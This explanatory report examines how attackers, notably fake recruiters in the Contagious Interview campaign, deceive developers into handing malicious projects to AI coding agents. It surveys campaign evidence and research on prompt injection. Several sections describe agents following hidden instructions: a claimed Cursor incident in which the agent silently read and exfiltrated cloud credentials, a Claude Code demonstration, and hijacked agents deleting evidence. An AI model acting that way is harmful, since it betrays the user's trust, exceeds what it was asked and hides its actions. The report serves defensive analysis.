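# Delegation to AI agents as a social engineering pathway: when a user hands over an attacker's material

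## What the pathway is and how it differs from similar attacks

In social engineering through delegation, an attacker deceives a person, who then gives the attacker's files, text or links to an AI agent. The agent works on them with the person's own access to computers, accounts and data. The attacker doesn't need to reach the agent directly. Researchers have long studied how people are deceived and have more recently studied how AI models are, but the combination seems to have received less attention.

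An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by running programs or sending messages. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its agent for programmers, says that without tools the model could only answer in text. With tools, it works in a loop, choosing the steps toward the user's goal and using each result to decide what to do next. If a user asks it to fix a project's failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, look for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again.

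### What a coding agent can reach

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI agent that reads, changes and runs software, often on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic, it can open the files in the project folder (and others if the user permits), see the recent history of changes, and run any command the user could. It also reads the project instruction file, which contains directions for coding agents working on the project, and can use any extensions the user has set up, such as connections to outside services or a web browser.

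The part about commands matters most because a developer's computer gives access to much more than the computer itself. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) describes such machines as a way into source code, the systems that build and release software, and the live systems customers use. The attackers Microsoft tracked sought cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets, the contents of password managers, and the signing keys that developers use to prove a program comes from them.

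How much of this an agent can access depends on its settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes fairly narrow defaults for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On the user's own computer, Codex can change files only in the current project folder and in temporary folders, has no network access, and must ask before exceeding these limits. Users can widen or remove the limits. Running someone else's project often requires downloading software it depends on, so Codex may well ask a user to widen them during ordinary work.

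Delegation means giving an agent a task together with the access it needs to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that this is more than splitting up work, because authority and responsibility pass along with the task and somebody has to answer for the result. The paper also borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, the paper puts the edge of that zone at the model's safety training and its standing instructions, so the model carries out any request that doesn't break a hard rule. A request such as "Get this program working" is well inside the zone.

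### Deceiving people and deceiving models

Social engineering is deceiving a person into doing something harmful, without breaking a technical defence. The glossary page *social engineering*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several official definitions, all of which involve a human target. The shortest describe tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. A longer one adds unauthorised access and fraud, and describes the deceiver associating with the individual "to gain confidence and trust". Most of this wording is about getting people to reveal secrets, but on the delegation pathway the user need not reveal anything and instead gives the attacker's material to an AI agent.

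Prompt injection is text that a third party writes to make a model do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI and compares it to phishing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) supports the comparison by explaining that early attacks simply told the model what to do, while the most effective recent ones use a plausible story, such as an email about a staff restructuring with a claim that the assistant already has authorisation. The comparison is useful to people who design defences, but it obscures who was deceived, which matters here because the first to be deceived is a person.

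*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that prompt injection works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. In the post's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf.

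The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. It had some authority from the person who started it and some from a standing permission of its own, and it had no way to keep the two separate. Hardy also briefly mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse. A program runs with the authority of whoever starts it, so an attacker only needs to get someone to run a hostile program.

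Handed-over material (whatever a user received from someone else and passes to an agent) can do harm in two ways. It may contain text that misleads the agent, which is prompt injection. Or it may contain an ordinary harmful program, which the agent runs because the user asked it to, without any text having to mislead it. The pathway therefore only partly overlaps with prompt injection, and preventing all prompt injection would not stop the second kind of attack.

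### The candidate and the four conditions

Suppose an attacker posing as a recruiter contacts a software developer who is looking for work. The conversation goes well, and the attacker sends a take-home project, a programming task that job candidates do on their own computers. The project contains malicious code. The developer opens the folder with a coding agent and asks it to get the project working. The agent installs what the project needs and starts it, which runs the attacker's program with access to everything the developer can reach.

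The recruiter's side of this is real, in that Microsoft dates one campaign of fake job interviews back to at least December 2022. The agent is the newer part. An attack belongs to the pathway if it meets four conditions:

1. The user is honest and wants nothing harmful done.
2. An attacker persuades the user, by deception, to take the material and use it.
3. The user passes the material to an agent.
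4. The agent acts on it with the user's access.

Each of these excludes something that people might otherwise confuse with the candidate's case.

If the user is dishonest, the attack is a person misusing an agent. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) studies one version, in which a malicious user exploits a weakness in an online service by instructing the agent through which people use it. The paper does not cover attacks on somebody else's agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) distinguishes its attack from jailbreaking, the practice of talking a model out of its safety rules. In jailbreaking, the user is the adversary, whereas the paper's attacker turns the user's agents against the user, for instance through an email attachment that the user has asked them to process. Suspicion of the user makes sense if the user may be the attacker. But the candidate would answer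 any question about their motives truthfully, and those reassuring answers would not show whether the material was malicious.

In a similar attack, no one persuades or lies to the user, and the agent runs into hostile material by itself. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web agent that a user has asked only to fill in a survey. A pop-up appears that requires identity verification, and the agent types in the user's personal details and carries on. Deceptions of this kind worked 67.5% of the time on average across five web agent frameworks, all running the 2024 model GPT-4o.

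Wu and colleagues define their attack by asking whether the page contradicts what the agent already knows and whether the action the attacker wants fits the user's goal. If the page contradicts nothing and the action fully matches the goal, they do not count the case as an attack of their kind, and they attribute any remaining risk to the task itself. The candidate's case can meet both conditions and so fall outside their definition. The attacker and the candidate both want the agent to run the project.

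The usual threat model for prompt injection has a similar gap. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who can write to outside content that the agent later retrieves, but cannot alter the agent, its standing instructions or the user's request. Security then means that the agent's actions stay consistent with what the user intends, whatever the outside content contains. This works as long as the user's intention is sound. But a fake recruiter has already shaped that intention by lying to the candidate, so an agent can faithfully run the project as the candidate wants and still do the damage. This difference from similar attacks probably has the largest consequences for defence.

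If the user never hands the material over, there are two possibilities. In one, the candidate runs the project themselves, and the attack resembles ordinary phishing. The definitions of phishing that NIST collects describe people disclosing personal information after a bogus email or fake website deceives them. In these cases, the person who believes the lie also acts on it. On the delegation pathway, the agent acts on a lie that the candidate believed.

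In the other kind of attack, the attacker writes to the agent instead of the user. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 320 scripted frauds and also calls it social engineering. In its definition, the attacker knows some facts about the user and holds a conversation of several turns with the user's agent, which has tools, only through message channels outside the user's device. The attack succeeds if the agent makes tool calls that lose money or leak sensitive information. A script might start by asking for $50 for parking and work up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. On the Chinese-language half of the tasks, success rates ran from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B.

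The candidate might well suffer the losses in that definition, but the attack would not meet it. The rules set by He and colleagues bar the attacker from planting instructions in anything the agent's tools return, so that every bad action comes from the agent's own decisions under pressure in conversation. The fake recruiter puts pressure only on the candidate, in a conversation the agent may never see. The agent receives a folder and a short, sincere request from its own user. In the easier levels of the benchmark, the agent can also check a story by calling a relative, who will truthfully deny it. The candidate's agent would most obviously check with the candidate, who thinks the recruiter is genuine.

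Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, describes a broader category, "synthetic" social engineering, which is any deliberate deception that exploits an AI agent's responses to social cues, such as a claim of authority, to pull the agent away from what its user authorised. The sender may be a person, a script or another agent, but the recipient must be an AI. This definition excludes the recruiter's story, which a person hears and believes, but could cover a misleading note left in the project for the agent.

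*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse order, in which attackers first compromise an agent and then use it to mislead its user.

The pathway also requires the agent to have access that an attacker can misuse. Suppose the candidate's agent works on a separate computer or virtual machine that holds no valuable data or passwords and is wiped afterwards. The recruiter has still deceived the candidate, and the agent may still run the hostile program, but the program has nothing of the candidate's to steal. A chatbot without tools, which only explains the code, also lacks the necessary access. In OpenAI's terms, the attacker has a source (a way to influence the system) but no sink (an ability that does harm if misused). This protection ends if the candidate hears that the project works and then runs it on their own machine, which is the older kind of attack, where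 the victim runs the program themselves.

### Two borderline cases

A developer looking for an add-on for their coding agent finds a popular one on the code-hosting site GitHub and installs it, though nobody recommended it to them. The add-on turns out to be hostile. The developer is honest and gave the add-on to the agent, which uses it with the developer's access, so whether this case is an example of the pathway depends only on whether an attacker persuaded the developer to install it.

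*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ways developers end up with hostile projects that look trustworthy. In the first, attackers inflate a malicious project's popularity with fake stars, the site's equivalent of likes. The stars are a lie meant to get people to install the project, and they act as a recommendation even though they address nobody in particular. This seems to count as social engineering, although the NIST wording about associating with an individual would probably exclude it. In the second, attackers take over the account of someone who maintains a project that earned its popularity honestly. This is an attack on the supplier and falls outside the definition, because the developer's good opinion of the project isn't based on a lie.

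Neither the developer nor the agent can easily tell which of these has happened, so a definition that depends on it doesn't help much in deciding what the agent should do when the add-on arrives. From that point on, the danger is the same. Zhu and colleagues test coding agents on poisoned projects without specifying how the developer came to choose them. The distinction is more useful for working out what else might have prevented the harm. A warning about fake popularity could have protected the first developer but not the second.

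In the other case, a stranger sends an employee a document with a false story. The employee believes the story and passes both on to a colleague, who asks an agent to act on the document. The sensible reading is that persuasion can pass through other people, as long as the attacker's deception is the reason the user hands the material over. That holds here even though the attacker persuaded the employee and the agent's user has never heard of the stranger. The story is also more credible to the user because it comes from a colleague. If the employee had merely come across the document somewhere, with no story attached, the case would look more like the hostile web page.

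Boots separates who sent a message from whether evidence supports its claims, and both of these from whether the user has permitted the requested action. The user can truthfully say that the forwarded document came from a colleague, but this establishes only the last sender. The document may still be false or hostile, and the colleague has not, by forwarding it, approved any instructions it contains for an agent. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar concern about long chains of AI agents, where a request that looks harmless at every link can pass through many of them before anyone questions it. Here the first two links are people, the colleague and then the user, and the user has the better excuse for not questioning the document.

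## Fake-recruiter campaigns and how they persuade developers

The fake recruiter in the candidate's case has many real counterparts. Security firms and police forces have followed one such campaign, Contagious Interview, for several years. Its operators pose as employers and get software developers to run a malicious program during a fake hiring process. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, named the campaign and attributed it with "moderate confidence" to a group sponsored by North Korea.

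### From the first reports to autumn 2026

North Korean groups used fake job offers before Contagious Interview. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) mentions campaigns against job seekers in the defence industry going back to 2020. In 2022, Google warned that fake recruiters had emailed 250 people at ten media, internet and software companies, claiming to represent Disney, Google and Oracle.

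Microsoft dates the start of Contagious Interview to December 2022 or earlier, while MITRE's *Contagious Interview* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack groups, gives 2023. Unit 42 described a second campaign alongside it, Wagemole, in which North Koreans look for jobs abroad that they aren't allowed to hold. The two campaigns have turned out to be closely connected.

In September 2024, the FBI warned the cryptocurrency industry about North Korean social engineering more generally. SentinelLABS's *Contagious Interview* reports that between March and June 2025, people in the campaign looked up what security researchers knew about their servers. In November 2025, CSIRT KNF, the cybersecurity team of Poland's financial regulator, warned financial firms about fake recruitment by organised and often state-backed groups, according to its *Socjotechnika grup APT w procesach rekrutacyjnych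 i relacjach biznesowych* (2026).

The most detailed accounts came out in April 2026. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026), written for the security company Expel, describes a group Expel calls HexagonalRodent. Trend Micro, another security company, reported on what the attackers do with their victims' software projects.

On 18 September 2026, seven agencies from four governments issued a joint advisory reporting at least 30,000 infected devices in more than 100 countries. *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) lists the agencies, which include the FBI, Japan's National Police Agency and two German intelligence services.

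Attackers are also starting to use this approach on people with influence over widely used software. The day before the advisory, the Rust Project, which maintains the Rust programming language, warned that attackers were inviting its members to video calls about jobs or collaborations and then pushing them to install something. According to Zorz (2026), in *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways*, Rust developers had faced a similar wave in June, and in August attackers briefly compromised a Rust code library in the same way. Zorz adds that it's hard to tell yet whether the latest attacks belong to the same campaign as the earlier ones.

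### Why the group has so many names

The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) lists ten names for the activity, including WaterPlum, Famous Chollima, PurpleBravo and Void Dokkaebi. The names don't all refer to the same thing. Unit 42 used "Contagious Interview" for a campaign, and MITRE uses it for a group. In *OtterCandy, malware used by WaterPlum*, Koike treats WaterPlum as a group that runs Contagious Interview and one other campaign, and divides the group into several clusters.

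Hutchins introduced the name HexagonalRodent because each security firm defines groups from its own evidence and publishes only part of it, so outsiders can't check whether two names cover the same people. The malware can't show this either, because several North Korean groups use versions of it. Hutchins has "medium-high confidence" that HexagonalRodent is part of Famous Chollima. But that name also covers North Koreans who do remote IT work under false identities, and Hutchins saw no sign of HexagonalRodent doing this. The government agencies reported that some members of WaterPlum do. Both findings can be true if HexagonalRodent is one part of a larger organisation. Because different names may cover the same people, victim counts published under them should not be added together.

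### What the attribution rests on

In a January report on PurpleBravo, The Hacker News (2026) described control servers at 17 hosting providers, which the operators managed from Chinese internet addresses and through a private network service that North Korean attackers have often used. This suggests a link to North Korea, but other people can use the same service.

The overlap with the IT workers is stronger. Starks (2026), in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*, quotes the agencies' finding that members of WaterPlum and North Korean IT workers used the same internet addresses to reach "laptop farms" and to apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. At a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps employers' laptops running so that a remote worker appears to live in the country. Japanese authorities dismantled one such farm and found evidence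 that the group had moved several hundred million yen in cryptocurrency abroad. In announcing the joint attribution, Japan's National Police Agency (2026) credits the findings to police investigation and information from private companies.

Hutchins also traced funds from at least 13 of the wallets in HexagonalRodent's records to an address that researchers already knew North Korea operated. That address has received over $1.1 million since 2023, though Hutchins couldn't tell whether all of it came from this campaign.

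The agencies go further and place the group under the 313 General Bureau of North Korea's Munitions Industry Department. The published evidence supports a North Korean link much better than it supports this specific claim, which may rest on unpublished intelligence. Microsoft's report describes the same campaign without naming a country. When the news site Indicator showed Hutchins material from another hiring scam, he called it "almost certainly North Korean".

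### The contact and the company

The first message often arrives through LinkedIn, another social media site, or a freelancing site. It offers a good job, typically at a cryptocurrency or AI company. Real recruiters also message strangers this way, so an unexpected message is weak evidence of fraud.

Sometimes the developer contacts the attacker first. HexagonalRodent also advertised jobs on career sites and waited for applications. Zorz repeats the Rust Project's sensible advice to be wary of unsolicited approaches, but this does little for a candidate who answered an advertisement.

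The job market probably helps the attackers too. Hutchins argues that after years of layoffs, a developer who has sent hundreds of applications without an answer is likely to be less careful when an offer finally comes. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it's plausible.

Hutchins found that the attackers had prepared for careful candidates who would look the company up. They had created company websites, LinkedIn pages and entire invented leadership teams. Many of the portraits were AI-generated, and others came from real people's social media. In one case the group registered a company in Mexico. After an application arrived, a member of the group replied from the company's own email address. A candidate who checked the website, the staff, the email address and even the company register could therefore find something reassuring each time, and a real start-up might have little more to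 show.

The attackers spend considerable time and money on fake companies, and a single suspicious applicant can expose one. Hutchins suspects that fake companies still succeed much more often than cold messages. Generative AI has made them cheaper, since the group used it for the websites as well as the portraits.

Other attackers use the names of real companies. CyberMaterial reports that the security company Proofpoint discovered a campaign with suspected North Korean ties that impersonated a cryptocurrency platform, a pharmaceutical firm and a mortgage company, among others. A search would confirm that the employer is real but not that the recruiter works there, a problem discussed in a later section.

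The recruiter might even believe the job is real. A reporter for Indicator interviewed for a job with one of these operations, which had used a succession of fake company names, and spoke to six of its workers. An expert told Indicator that the operation used foreign go-betweens, "unwitting or witting", to convince its targets. An unwitting go-between isn't lying, so even a candidate who is good at spotting liars would see no signs of deceit.

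### The conversation and the task

Microsoft describes a fake hiring process with the same steps as a real one, including technical discussions, assignments and follow-ups. The FBI warns of North Korean attackers who hold long conversations to build rapport, write fluent or nearly fluent English, and sometimes impersonate people the victim knows. The usual advice to watch for clumsy language is little help against them. By the time the assignment arrives, the candidate may have spent hours with people who understand the work and seem interested in hiring them.

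Greig reports that North Korean IT workers used face-swapping and text-to-speech software when they interviewed as job applicants. Fake recruiters might use the same tools when they interview candidates, but this is a guess.

The deception relies most on the take-home project. Hutchins points out that companies often ask applicants to fix, extend or audit a program and return it later, and the attackers ask for the same things. Their projects are on well-known code-hosting sites and look like ordinary software, such as a blockchain game in one of Microsoft's examples. A candidate can't do much with a broken program without running it, and refusing to run it looks like refusing the test, which makes it hard to get hired.

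Some candidates read the code first, but Hutchins describes the harmful parts as subtle. In many of the projects, the hostile program starts when the candidate opens the folder in a popular code editor and confirms that they trust it. In case the candidate declines, the attackers include another hostile part that runs when the candidate starts the software itself to begin the task.

Some targets asked an AI model to look for problems before running anything. The leading models often found the hostile parts easily, according to Hutchins, and several targets then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. Expel later saw members of the group asking American AI models to check the group's own tests for malware. Hutchins infers that they wanted to produce tests that would pass such a check. That seems right, so the models' earlier successes may not predict how well they detect later tests.

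The attackers in these accounts designed their projects for a person to open and run. If the candidate gives one to a coding agent instead, the fake recruiter doesn't need to change the cover story.

### The pressure to run it

Microsoft thinks the campaign works partly because it reaches job seekers "during periods of high motivation and time pressure". The attackers can add to this pressure. In one version, the candidate visits a fake interview site, encounters an invented technical fault, and receives instructions for fixing it that actually install the malware. Zorz likewise lists technical difficulties and interview requirements among the pretexts.

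Someone applying for a technical job has a particular reason not to give up at this point, because software often fails to start on a new computer and fixing this is part of the skill the employer is supposedly testing. Asking whether the test is safe may also seem to accuse the interviewer of a crime. Most take-home projects are presumably harmless, so a developer who has completed several without trouble has learned to cooperate. But one bad project can do far more harm than losing a job offer, and the candidate has no obvious moment to compare the two.

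How much each of these pressures contributes is unknown. Microsoft and Expel studied infected machines and the attackers' servers, and neither reports how many developers received a project and declined to run it. A campaign that infects thousands of people could be very persuasive, or moderately persuasive and sent to very many developers.

### The theft

Once the program runs, it opens a hidden way into the computer. The attackers were looking for credentials and wallets, but Microsoft also observed them collecting documents, images and source code, taking screenshots, and recording what victims typed or copied. Hutchins found control panels that let an operator browse a victim's files and take over the screen, keyboard and mouse from a web browser.

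All this happens in the background, so the victim may well notice nothing. In the few cases where Expel's customers opened a test on a work computer, leading security products did not immediately raise an alert. Hutchins thinks this is probably because the attackers wrote their programs in languages the victims used every day, so the activity looked like ordinary development work. He adds that most personal computers have no such protection.

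The damage often extends beyond the developer. The agencies warned that attackers can use a developer's infected computer to get into the employer's systems. Greig writes that the attackers also keep access to job seekers' computers in the hope that the victims will be hired somewhere more valuable, and that other North Koreans have used victims' identity documents to get jobs.

### Who was affected, and how investigators counted

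The agencies name individual web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists as the main targets. Microsoft has also seen the campaign target developers at business software providers and media companies, and the emails Proofpoint found went mainly to American organisations in technology, education, business services and finance. iTnews' *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* reports that fake offers are now so common that applicants regularly screen recruiters.

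Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* adds a count of infected software projects. The published figures measure quite different things:

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, via Greig | Devices infected between December 2025 and July 2026 | At least 30,000 |
| Government agencies, via The Hacker News | Wallets that lost funds or account credentials | Over 7,000 |
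| Government agencies, via The Hacker News | Value of stolen cryptocurrency | At least $10.71 million |
| Hutchins | Infected systems in one group's database | 2,726 |
| Hutchins | Wallets in the same database | 26,584 |
| Hutchins | Value held in wallets added from January to March 2026 | Up to $12 million |
| Trend Micro | Public software projects containing the attackers' code in late March 2026 | More than 750 |
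| CyberMaterial | Emails sent over six weeks in spring | More than 250, to nearly 100 organisations |
| iTnews | Victims identified | At least 230 |

Hutchins's wallet count is almost four times the agencies' count, even though it comes from one group and less than a tenth as many devices. The counts are compatible because Hutchins counted every wallet the group had recorded, nearly ten per system, whereas the agencies counted wallets from which the attackers had taken money or credentials.

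The $12 million figure is the value of what the wallets held, and many of them had hardware protection that would probably have stopped the attackers from emptying them. Hutchins tried to work out the actual losses and found it "essentially impossible". The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users* reported that the group "stole up to $12 million", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

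Hutchins obtained these numbers because the attackers had accidentally left a database exposed. The panel connected to it showed each wallet's balance, sorted by team and team member, but had no way to spend the funds. Hutchins concluded that managers used it to track their workers' performance. The records contained six team numbers and 31 campaign labels. Hutchins describes the figure of 31 operators as an inference, which assumes that each operator had one label.

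The agencies' total of stolen cryptocurrency works out at about $360 per infected device. A few very large thefts could account for most of that total, with many victims losing no cryptocurrency. The figure also leaves out stolen passwords, identity documents and employers' data. Greig and Starks give the agencies' device count but don't explain how the agencies reached it. The count is the best estimate of the campaign's reach, but the public can't check it the way Hutchins's account of the database allows.

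### When a colleague's project carries the attack

Trend Micro's main finding is that the attacks spread to more developers through victims' software projects. A victim can spread the hostile code by accident, by publishing the test project or reusing part of it. The attackers also spread it deliberately, using their access to the victim's computer to add hostile code to the victim's other projects and disguising the change as the victim's own earlier work.

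The table's figure of 750 is a count of projects, which differs from the number of victims because one developer can have several infected projects and some projects belonged to the attackers themselves. The count also leaves out private projects and any that their owners had already cleaned. But at least 101 projects contained a tool that the attackers used to disguise their changes, which Trend Micro treats as direct evidence that the attackers had control of a developer's machine.

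Some of the infected projects belonged to organisations. Trend Micro found at least five at the software company DataStax, which has since cleaned them. On 2 March 2026, attackers made malicious changes to all four code repositories of Neutralinojs, a popular open-source project, and outside researchers found them three days later. Trend Micro can't confirm how either attack began, but it suspects that a fake recruiter first deceived someone with permission to change the code.

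Hutchins describes a case that shows more of the sequence. In March 2026, attackers compromised an add-on for code editors and used it to install malware. The malware's control server belonged to HexagonalRodent. Expel's records showed that on 9 March, nine days before the compromise became public, the group had infected a user with the same full name as the add-on's developer. Hutchins says this kind of attack is rare for the group and thinks the attackers may simply have searched their stolen credentials for something useful.

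Trend Micro compares the process to a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The comparison fairly describes how the attack could spread, but the count of projects doesn't show how many developers were infected through a colleague. In the accidental version, the next developer must also open the project and confirm that they trust it, as most people would with a colleague's project.

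Developers usually have good reason to trust a colleague's code, because they've seen the colleague's work and have no reason to doubt their honesty. After an attack of this kind, the colleague may still be competent and honest, but their code may be hostile. The colleague's name on a change shows at most which account or computer it came from. Asking whether they wrote the project may not help either, because they can truthfully say yes and may not know that anyone has altered it. It would be more useful to ask whether they recognise the latest changes or have recently run a project for a job interview, though people tend not to tell their current employer about interviews.

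Like the takeover of a genuinely popular project, this second attack usually falls outside the delegation pathway. The next developer has received no suspicious job offer that could alert them or any agent they ask to work on the project.

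## What changes when the candidate passes the project to an agent

Fake recruiters' projects work on people who have never used an AI agent. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of a software company, found one in its own community's chat workspace, where attackers had posted a fake job with a "coding challenge" that infected the computer of anyone who ran it. Using an agent could increase or reduce this danger for the candidate.

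Nobody seems to have measured the difference directly, for instance by giving the same hostile projects to two groups of developers and letting only one group use agents. Any comparison therefore has to rely on how agents work and on a few cases and experiments that each cover part of the question.

### The same project, by hand and through an agent

A candidate working by hand usually reads the setup instructions and the code relevant to the task. An agent is likely to read more, including files that few people open, such as the project instruction file. The extra reading can help it find hostile code, as the leading models often did in HexagonalRodent's tests, but it puts the candidate at risk if an attacker has written some of the text for agents. A person who read such text would probably find it strange, and would be very unlikely to send a stranger their passwords because of it.

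Delegation therefore matters much more for some hostile projects than for others. An ordinary harmful program does its damage whether the candidate or an agent runs it, though an agent might catch it. But if a project's only hostile content is instructions for agents, it is dangerous only when the candidate delegates it.

Delegation may also have small accidental benefits. An agent working outside the code editor might never trigger malicious code that runs only when someone opens and trusts the folder in the editor. It would still trigger malicious code that runs with the software itself, because the candidate asked the agent to start the software.

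A candidate who runs the project by hand sees each step as it happens, and an unexpected download might make an experienced developer stop. With an agent, the candidate may see only a scrolling record of actions and then a summary. The agent gets the result of every step, but it usually has no information about the recruiter. The candidate may remember that the recruiter dodged a question or that the company's staff seemed to have no past. Delegation therefore splits the warning signs between the two, and each set can look unremarkable on its own. The candidate could easily fix this by telling the agent how they got the project, but a candidate who believes the recruiter has little reason to think of it.

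People are also slow at this work, which sometimes protects them. A candidate who runs into an error has to read it and look for an explanation. They may leave it until the next day, and by then a friend may have mentioned fake recruiters. An agent moves between steps in seconds and treats the error as something to fix. This speed matters more when the agent itself carries out the theft step by step, because the candidate has less time to interrupt. It matters less once an ordinary harmful program is running in the background, since the agent no longer sets the pace.

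A program can normally reach whatever the candidate can reach, whether the candidate or an unrestricted agent starts it. Having a restricted agent start it can be safer than starting it by hand. For example, Codex's default settings block network access, so a harmful program would have trouble sending anything to the attacker. The candidate loses this protection if they allow network access so that the project can download what it needs.

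Delegation probably raises the risk most for candidates who give an agent full permissions and then do something else. It may well lower the risk for candidates who keep the restrictions on, especially if they would never have read the code themselves.

### Whether people notice that their agent has turned against them

To test how well people notice, Li and colleagues recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Nearly nine in ten had at least a bachelor's degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and about half used language models every day.

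The researchers built nine tasks in which the participant works with a compromised agent, and gave each participant three. In one, the participant is a hiring manager comparing CVs, and hidden text in one CV pushes that applicant up the ranking. In another, a developer asks for help adding a software library, and the agent recommends a malicious one because someone has tampered with its reference material. The attacks worked almost every time on GPT-4o, so nearly all participants had something to notice. The researchers didn't tell participants in advance that the study was about attacks.

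Each participant saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked neutral questions, such as whether anything about the output had seemed unusual. They generously counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Even so, only 8.6% of participants noticed with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. With the disclaimer, only 2.7% could also describe what had happened.

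Li and colleagues present these percentages as shares of users, but elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The lower figures are most likely shares of attacks, since each person faced three. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for the three groups. Because every participant faced attacks, the study can't show how often people would report something unusual about an honest agent. However the percentages are read, people missed most of the attacks.

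Participants' ratings of their own ability to spot problems with AI did not predict whether they noticed. Those who had rated themselves highly noticed 8.0% of the time, and the rest 8.9%.

Technical professionals did slightly worse than others, and none of them noticed anything in the library task. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of an agent's work without questioning how the agent does it. If so, the candidate, who is a developer, would be less likely to notice an attack, but the evidence is weak. Across all tasks with the basic disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for technical professionals and 9.6% for others, in groups of 69 and 114, and chance could easily produce that difference.

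The interrupting alert helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, it raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50%. In a task where a hijacked email agent leaked personal information and deleted the evidence, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The email task is closer to the candidate's situation, because the theft happens out of sight and the visible work looks fine. People who saw an alert but still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward. Some took the alert as a sign that the system was protecting them.

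Li and colleagues explain the low rates partly by a change in the user's question. People who get an unexpected email are supposed to ask "Is this safe?", but people who have delegated a task ask "Is this done?" The paper makes this argument in its background section but doesn't test it, since every participant used an agent and no comparison group did the same work without one. Some results fit the explanation. Only 24% of the people who got the opening disclaimer said they had noticed it, and one participant reported being "more focused on solving problems", though people absorbed in a task also miss things when they have no agent.

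The candidate has probably shifted from asking whether the project is safe to asking whether it works before the agent is involved. The recruiter has spent hours making the candidate want to finish the project, and a candidate who runs it by hand is also wondering whether it works yet. Delegation could still make things worse by removing the pauses in which the candidate might have thought about safety again. This claim is weaker than the paper's and seems more plausible.

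### A fake interview project written for an agent

The closest published match to the candidate's case is *The Take-Home Test* (June 2026), an article by the cloud security vendor Mitiga. It describes a fake recruiter's project that contained hidden instructions for coding agents but no malware.

It's unclear whether this really happened. Mitiga presents the attack as real, calling it an "incident", referring to a victim, and giving a timeline of "observed activity" with times to the second. However, it doesn't say who the victim was, when the attack took place or how it found out, and it offers no evidence that anyone else could check. Mitiga also says the attackers stole a long-lasting credential for live cloud systems, but then only lists what they could have done if the account had certain permissions. Client confidentiality could explain the missing names, but investigators of a real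 theft would normally know what the stolen account could do.

No other organisation seems to have confirmed the case, so it is best treated as a claimed incident. There is a real possibility that Mitiga staged it or pieced it together from several sources.

In Mitiga's account, the developer received a private invitation to a project on a trusted code-sharing site. The project looked complete, with documentation and guidelines for contributors. The developer opened it in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asked how to run it locally. The agent followed instructions hidden in the project, although an explanation would have answered the question. Without telling the developer, it read their cloud credentials, identified the account the credentials belonged to, listed the cloud systems it could reach, looked for other secrets, and sent what it had collected to the attacker.

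All of this took 1 minute and 51 seconds. Security software on the computer raised no alert, because developers routinely perform each of these actions. Cleaning the computer would not have ended the attackers' access, because the stolen credential worked from anywhere.

The attack needed several conditions to hold at once:

- The agent could run commands, and could do so without asking the developer about each one.
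- It accepted the hidden text as genuine guidance for the project.
- It could use a connection to an outside service that came with the project, which is how the information left the computer.
- The developer kept a valuable, long-lasting credential on the computer they used for the interview.

Changing any of these would have prevented the theft or made it much less serious. An interview test has no obvious need for the developer's cloud password, so a request for permission to read it might have made the developer suspicious, though people often approve such requests without much thought.

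Based on Mitiga's description, a candidate who ran the project by hand would have lost nothing. An attacker who relies on this method can't compromise candidates who work without an agent, which may be one reason the well-documented campaigns still use ordinary malware.

### Mozilla 0DIN's demonstration

In the same month, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in generative AI, published a demonstration attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, they showed that a normal-looking project with no malicious code could lead Claude Code to give an attacker control of the developer's computer. The developer only had to ask the agent to get the project running. The attacker could then steal passwords and keys, and install something to keep their access.

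The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* mentions job postings, tutorials and chat messages as ways to spread such a project. These were suggestions about how attackers might use the method, and the demonstration involved no recruiter or deceived candidate. Neither outlet quotes a reply from Anthropic.

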